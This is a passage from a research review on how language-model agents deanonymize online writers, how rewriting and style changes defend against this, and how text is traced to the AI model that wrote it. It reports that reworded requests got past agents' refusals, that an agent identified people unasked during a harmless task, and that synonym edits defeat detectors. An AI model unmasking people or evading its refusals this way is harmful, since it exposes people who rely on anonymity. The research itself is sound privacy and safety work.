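Lermen and colleagues conjecture that their attack would keep about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, but their experiment is too small to support this. That precision would require a false alarm rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 targets without a match. The estimate must therefore come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 caused a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 5,000 targets is still compatible with an actual rate as high as 0.06%, which would make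 the precision about 1.5%.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) used real chatbot conversations to test whether a provider could link anonymous conversations to users whose earlier conversations it had on file. The candidate set was open, meaning that some of the anonymous users were not on file. The provider could link at least one conversation for 50–75% of coding-agent users, though the study had only about 30 of them, and for up to about 10% of general chatbot users. At the match threshold that gave these results, it also wrongly matched 10% of the users who were not on file. For general chatbot users, this means about one wrong match for each correct one if equal numbers are on file and not on file, and more if most are not.

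### Would it work on people who are hiding?

The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names, so they probably revealed more than someone trying to stay anonymous would. The cleaned profiles still contained institutions, places and the names of colleagues. The two halves of a Reddit history are also likely to be more alike than a person's main account and one created to hide something.

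Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other people, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly about them more often. This is plausible, but precision would still fall if people who hide are harder to identify, because the attacker would make fewer correct identifications and just as many wrong ones.

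Lermen also described the work in a blog post, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*. In the comments on the forum version, one reader objected that the test users were not trying to stay anonymous, and another thought that a test on real interviews came closest to realistic conditions. The interviews, which Anthropic had published in redacted form, were with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research and named 11 of them. Nobody had published the true identities, so the researchers had to check the names by hand, and they judged nine to be correct.

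Another possible problem is that the models had probably been trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts. Lermen and colleagues reply that longer reasoning improved the results, so memory can't be the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, because Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models name people about whom they learned only a little in training. Lermen and colleagues also make a better argument, that even if memory does help, the danger is still real for people on any site that ends up in training data.

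*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured the role of memory more directly, using 822 artificial interviews generated from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. Without web search, three open-weight models correctly named 15–28% of the people. With search, the best models of any kind reached 47–48%. In about half of the successes with search for two of the open-weight models, the model had searched for the name before it appeared in any result. Both memory and search contribute to identification, so blocking only one would leave much of the risk.

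### Rewriting the text

Removing names is not enough to keep a text anonymous. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) altered, in several ways, 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or small group. They then had three models with web search try to identify the speakers again, and measured how much information about the speakers' backgrounds and views remained in the altered text.

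| Treatment | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other explicit identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| AURA, the researchers' method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Replacing words with heavy random noise | 0 | 0% |

AURA uses a model with web search to find which details could identify the speaker, then rewrites the passages that contain them. It works much better than a simple rewrite but loses about a quarter of the information. Wen and Li replaced identifying details with false ones, which cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%. Some models still named the right person, treating the contradictions as transcription errors.

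Rewriting text can help a lot against attacks that rely on style. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the score of Zhang and Zhang's agent only from 0.827 to 0.762, but rewriting the features that had revealed the author lowered it to 0.561, close to guessing. In the test without suspects, the top-three success rate fell from 15.6% to 3.5% with paraphrasing and to 1.2% with the targeted rewrite. However, Pham and colleagues found that rewriting had a negligible effect on linking chatbot conversations. This is probably because their attack used embeddings, which mainly capture subject matter.

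Rewriting each post separately can also leave habits that show up across a whole account. Ma and colleagues instead chose among possible rewrites to make an account's posts, taken together, look more like other people's. With 16 blog posts, the right blogger still ranked in the top eight of 250 for 61% of accounts, compared with 84% and 94% for two methods that treated each post separately. This is better protection, but still poor for someone who needs to stay hidden.

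### Changing one's own style

People can also disguise their writing by hand, a practice that Brennan and colleagues named adversarial stylometry in 2012. Small changes can defeat a simple method. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) reports that Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the result of a standard attribution method on the Federalist Papers in 2006 by altering 14 words per thousand. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a test with forty authors in which deceptive writing cut precision from over 80% to below 10%.

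However, the survey notes that people who disguise their style tend to use shorter sentences and simpler words, which may reveal the disguise. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) points out that consciously changing everything one writes is impractical at scale. Asking a language model to imitate someone else is easier, but *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that this does not fool methods that check whether a particular person wrote a text.

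The larger problem is that changing one's writing style doesn't remove identifying details. Someone who mentions a rare job, a small town and an unusual hobby is still easy to find. Against the kind of attack that Lermen and colleagues describe, omitting such details should help more than changing style.

### Limits on data and on models

Lermen considers restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure. Platforms can limit how quickly programs download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. This should make it more expensive to compare tens of thousands of accounts, but none of these studies measured by how much. It would do little against an agent that investigates one person through ordinary web search, and it can't protect posts already in public archives, where Lermen and colleagues got some of their Reddit data.

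Model refusals are a weak defense against deanonymization. Zhang and Zhang found that the model typically rejected only overt requests to deanonymize someone, and Li and colleagues saw no refusals at all. Lermen's agents sometimes refused, but small changes to the request avoided this. The separate steps of deanonymizing someone also look like normal work, since many people have good reasons to summarize a profile or compare two lists. Ko and colleagues found that an agent could identify people without being asked. In their controlled test, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an apparently harmless task.

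In Wen and Li's test, telling models to protect privacy cut their average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But among the answers that withheld a name, in 37% the model had already found it in its searches, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. An attacker would leave the instruction out, and anyone running a downloaded model can remove its safety training. These measures are therefore more useful for preventing accidental identification than for stopping a determined attacker.

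### Who is most exposed

People are easiest to identify when they post for years under one username, mention specific facts about their lives, and have a public profile that lists the same facts. A single post from a new account gives an attacker much less evidence, though one unusual detail may be enough. Activists, whistleblowers and people hiding from an abuser may be more careful than the users in these tests, but a correct match could do them far more harm.

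People who didn't write the text are also at risk. Wen and Li found that when the correct name had appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. An employer screening applicants might not check such a match, and the applicant might never find out about it.

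## Tracing a text to the AI system that produced it: Yampolskiy's work and current tests

Model attribution means determining which AI system produced a text. In some ways it is easier than attributing a text to a person. An investigator can have each candidate system write thousands of samples on any topic, and can sometimes look up the exact probability a candidate assigns to each word. But developers keep replacing their systems with new versions, and the true source may not be among the candidates.

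### From game bots to artimetrics

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy worked on this problem long before chatbots could write well. In *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007) used techniques for recognizing people by their behavior to identify game-playing programs. They reported that it was feasible both to recognize a bot and to verify its identity this way.

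Ali, Hindi and Yampolskiy (2011) moved on to text in *Evaluation of authorship attribution software on a Chat bot corpus*. They collected logs of chatbots talking to each other and to people, tried to identify the bots from their language, and again reported that the approach was feasible. Chatbots of that period mostly relied on hand-written rules and stock replies, so success with them is weak evidence that the approach works on language models.

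The 2012 paper *Linguistic profiling and behavioral drift in chat bots* reported that chatbots' style changed over time, which made them harder to identify. Its repository entry lists it as withdrawn, so the result is weak evidence. The concern about drift was reasonable, though, and has come up again with language models.

In *Artimetrics*, Yampolskiy and Gavrilova (2012) set out the wider program. Artimetrics identifies robots, software agents and virtual-world avatars by their appearance, behavior or output, much as biometrics identifies people. Yampolskiy and Gavrilova were mainly worried about security and fraud, and wanted methods that would work without a central authority to vouch for each machine.

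### Can output alone prove its source?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, asked how far such methods could go in principle. The paper is chiefly about biology. It imagines a laboratory with 50 naturally evolved organisms and 50 engineered ones, and asks whether scientists could sort them correctly. Yampolskiy calls the general version the Generalized Sample Attribution Problem: given some output and several algorithms that might have produced it, choose the right one. His argument that output cannot settle the matter goes roughly as follows:

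1. With unlimited computing power, both engineered and evolutionary algorithms can produce any computable output.
2. If someone can capture the statistical properties of one algorithm's output, another algorithm can imitate them.
3. Output alone therefore never gives certainty about which algorithm produced it.

The first premise matters less than it seems to, because an algorithm that can produce an output may still be very unlikely to. A program that types random letters could produce a Federalist essay, but nobody would consider it a serious candidate. Yampolskiy excludes random algorithms for much the same reason. The remaining candidates also differ in how likely they are to produce a given text, and the likelihood ratio measures that difference. Suppose two language models can both produce every possible text, but one typically gives each token of its own writing a probability 5% higher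 than the other does. Over 200 tokens, the ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,000 to 1.

The second premise is more serious. If an imitator matched the original's probabilities exactly, the likelihood ratio would be 1 for every text, and no test could improve on the prior odds. A rough imitation, however, is not enough to prevent attribution. Developers often train a small "distilled" model to reproduce the behavior of a larger one, its teacher. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained simple classifiers to tell three such models from their teachers. The classifiers were right 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But nobody had designed these models to escape attribution, and a deliberate imitator might do better.

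The conclusion follows, but it rules out only certainty. Yampolskiy allows "probabilistic estimates" and accepts that anyone who can watch the generator produce the text can be certain about the process. For a chatbot, the provider's logs come close to such direct observation. In his abstract, he goes further and calls the problem unsolvable in the general case if computing power is unlimited and the prior odds are equal. But a case with equal prior odds can still be decided when the likelihood ratio is 17,000 to 1.

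Yampolskiy points out that both evolved and engineered things can have useless leftovers, such as the wings of flightless birds and the ashtrays on airplanes, so these leftovers do little to favor either explanation. But he lists watermarks and programmers' comments among the signs that can conclusively show engineering. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, since an evolutionary process with unlimited resources could produce those signs too. It makes more sense to treat them as evidence for engineering with an enormous likelihood ratio.

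### Designometry

The same paper introduces designometry, which means inferring the maker of any artifact, or the maker's properties, from the artifact itself. It covers artimetrics, stylometry, and the work of bomb investigators and experts on art forgery. In *Designometry*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy later divided it into the questions of whether an object is an artifact and, if so, who made it.

They propose that any object containing writing is an artifact. For a text, the answer to the first question is therefore always yes, and whether a person or a chatbot wrote it is part of the second question. The second question can have several answers, because one company trained the model and someone else wrote the prompt. Model attribution identifies only the model, so a teacher can't learn from it which student used the model.

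Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish intentional signatures, such as a painter's name or a digital watermark, from unintentional ones, such as fingerprints. A model's style is an unintentional signature. They also recommend using evidence from outside the artifact, including log files and whether a suspected maker existed at the time. For example, a text posted in 2024 can't have come from a model first trained in 2026, however similar the style.

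### Recognizing a model's style

Simple word counts can reveal differences between models. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist compared hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini used "high blood sugar" 158 times and "blood glucose levels" only once, while ChatGPT used "high blood sugar" 25 times. She also computed Delta, a standard measure of the distance between texts based on common words. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was 0.92 from ChatGPT's whole collection and 1.49 from Gemini's. The sample was part of ChatGPT's collection, which made the first distance somewhat smaller, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

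Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale for Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection. They trained three classifiers with different designs and training texts to recognize four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. The system named a family only if all three classifiers agreed, because wrongly naming a source could do serious harm.

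The three classifiers disagreed on 1.06% of 200,000 new texts, 50,000 from each family. When they agreed, they were right 99.88% of the time. Requiring agreement helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. Given their individual error rates of about 1.5%, 0.6% and 2.4%, independent mistakes would have made all three wrong together on fewer than one text, but they agreed on the same wrong family for 234. Bitton and colleagues did not examine which features the classifiers relied on, so the result doesn't show how much of the signal was style in the narrow sense.

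### Unfamiliar models and new versions

The 99.88% figure applies to a closed set of four model families. Bitton and colleagues also used 13,000 prompts to test the system on four models that its classifiers had never seen. The system should give no answer for texts by these models, and it gave none for 99.3% of the texts by phi-4 and all of those by Grok-1. It gave no answer for 65% of the texts by Mixtral and attributed 26% to OpenAI. It attributed 74.2% of the texts by DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI.

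In a collection with equal numbers of texts by OpenAI's models and DeepSeek-R1, only about 57% of the texts labeled "OpenAI" would be OpenAI's. Classifiers can agree on the wrong candidate when a text's source resembles that candidate more than the others.

The resemblance could come from DeepSeek training its model on OpenAI's output, or from similar training data or methods. A teacher model's style can survive distillation. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested. This is compatible with the finding that classifiers can tell students from teachers, since a student can be closer to its teacher than to any other candidate without matching it exactly.

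Their method, called ATLAS, works much like the Federalist analysis, but uses language models instead of word counts. They adapt a separate copy of one open model to each family's writing, then compare the probabilities that the copies give to each token of a passage. They also cap each token's contribution so that one odd word can't decide the result.

To test it, they had five model families answer the same prompts, so that differences in topic couldn't reveal the source. The passages were 90 to 220 words long. They trained on passages from the oldest of four versions of each model and tested on passages from the newer ones. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

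| Test passages | Best earlier method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same model versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text and new instructions | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| New model versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

New model versions reduced attribution accuracy far more than new topics did. Models from the same developer still write somewhat alike, but an attribution system will become less accurate over time unless someone retrains it.

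### A test that needs no training

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, avoid training by using the suspected model's own probabilities. If the candidate models are known, the method computes how improbable the text is on average under each one and chooses the model with the lowest value, which amounts to comparing likelihoods.

They also have a test for a single suspected model when the alternative could be anyone, including a human. It has four steps:

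1. Run the model over the text and record the probability p that it gives to each token that actually comes next. Average −ln p over the whole text. The result, called the log-perplexity, measures how surprising the text is to the model.
2. At each position, use the model's probabilities for all possible tokens to calculate the value of −ln p that one would expect if the model itself chose the next token. The average of these values is the entropy.
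3. Subtract the entropy from the log-perplexity.
4. Attribute the text to the model if the difference is within a chosen tolerance t of zero.

Suppose that at every position a model chooses among three words with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The entropy is 1.04. A writer who uses the three words equally often produces an average surprise of 1.16, which is 0.12 higher. The standard deviation of the average is about 0.07 over 25 words, which could easily hide the difference, but only about 0.02 over 300 words.

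A writer who alternates between the first two words and never uses the third also produces an average surprise of 1.04, so the test wrongly attributes that writer's text to the model. Radvand and colleagues' limit on false accusations therefore covers only sources whose average surprise differs from the model's entropy by some minimum amount. Comparing two known candidates avoids this problem because the likelihood ratio would reflect the missing third word.

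They prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, but the proven limits are very loose. The chance of missing a text that the model did write is at most

2 · exp(−N · (t / (8.16 · ln K))²)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and K is the number in the model's vocabulary. With K = 128,000 and a tolerance of 0.5, this guarantees a miss rate below 1% only for texts of about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The case for using the test on an essay rests on experiments instead.

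In those experiments, Radvand and colleagues compared four open models using 300-token texts. They wrongly attributed a text to the suspected model at most 2% of the time. They missed at most 4% of the texts by Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, but 10–14% of those by Llama 3, probably because Llama 3 resembles Llama 2.

The test for a single suspected model identified between 72% and 100% of that model's texts while flagging at most 1% of human ones. It did worst on short factual passages by Qwen, where people and models tend to write similar things. The experiment compared the model's texts only with human ones, so it doesn't show how often the test would attribute one model's text to another.

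An investigator also needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, though repeated sampling can approximate them. These probabilities depend on the prompt, which someone who finds an anonymous text usually doesn't have.

### Short, paraphrased and mixed texts

Model attribution can work on short texts. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, distinguished GPT-4's writing from Wikipedia's with up to 98% accuracy using ten-sentence samples. The study tested one very uniform kind of text, and the models are now old. Radvand and colleagues found that their detection of AI text improved little beyond 30 to 150 tokens in most cases, with factual texts needing the most.

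Rewriting a text weakens the evidence of which model produced it but does not remove it. Modarres and colleagues tried to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had produced an answer, first using unchanged answers and then using answers altered in various ways. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Text | Correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 78% |
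| Everything paraphrased | 72% |
| Opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67% |
| Everything paraphrased, then the same features removed | 56% |

Layout and punctuation help considerably in identifying which model wrote a text, but anyone can change them. Word choice helps more, and some of its distinctive patterns remain even after another language model paraphrases the whole text. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the same method was right only 61–72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

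Small edits can reduce detection more than paraphrasing does, at least for some methods. When Radvand and colleagues used a stand-in model to tell AI text from human text, they detected 82.5% of the AI texts at a 5% false alarm rate. Paraphrasing reduced this to 74.2%, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it to 48.6%. A synonym that doesn't quite fit the sentence lowers the probability the model assigns to the text, so the text looks more human.

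Texts that people and AI systems write together are harder still to attribute. They are also common. Radvand and colleagues cite a publisher's finding that 36% of the abstracts in 7,177 submitted manuscripts contained some AI-generated text. Most of these methods give one answer for the whole text, and nobody can say in advance what that answer should be if a student wrote half of it. In the training-free test, human sentences push the score away from zero roughly in proportion to their share, so the result for a half-and-half essay depends largely on the chosen tolerance. As with the joint Federalist papers, a strong result for one author doesn't rule out a contribution from another. The partly paraphrased texts in the table don't show how well the methods handle mixed human and AI writing, because a second model did the rewriting.

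### Asking a model whether it wrote something

A model's answer about whether it wrote a text can be unreliable. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether it had written various answers to commonsense questions, and it recognized only 34.7% of its own. On a database programming task, it wrongly identified 66% of the answers written by a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as its own.

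The researchers then trained the small model to produce answers that DeepSeek would identify as its own. The rate at which DeepSeek did so rose from 66% to 78% on the programming task and from about 18% to 22% on the commonsense questions. The small model also got more answers right, although the training did not label answers as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek apparently based its decisions partly on whether an answer was good enough to be its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues with a similar result, in which models simply picked the answer they considered best.

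A chatbot's answer to "did you write this?" is therefore too weak as evidence for a teacher to rely on. The model's probabilities can still be good evidence of who wrote the text, as the training-free test shows, even if the model can't use them to answer the question.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a developer adds to a model's output, so detecting one doesn't depend on the model having a recognizable style. Radvand and colleagues describe a well-known method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone who knows the lists can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

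A watermark gives a much clearer basis for estimating a false alarm rate than style does, because the developer knows exactly what the signal is. But it works only if the developer added it and the investigator has the key or detection rule. Developers may have reasons not to add one. According to press reports cited by Radvand and colleagues, about 30% of ChatGPT users in an internal OpenAI survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a competitor didn't.

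Watermarks are also weaker in factual answers, where the model has fewer acceptable words to choose from. Bitton and colleagues note that small edits can damage them, and someone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a particular system produced at least part of a text, but its absence doesn't show that a human wrote the text.
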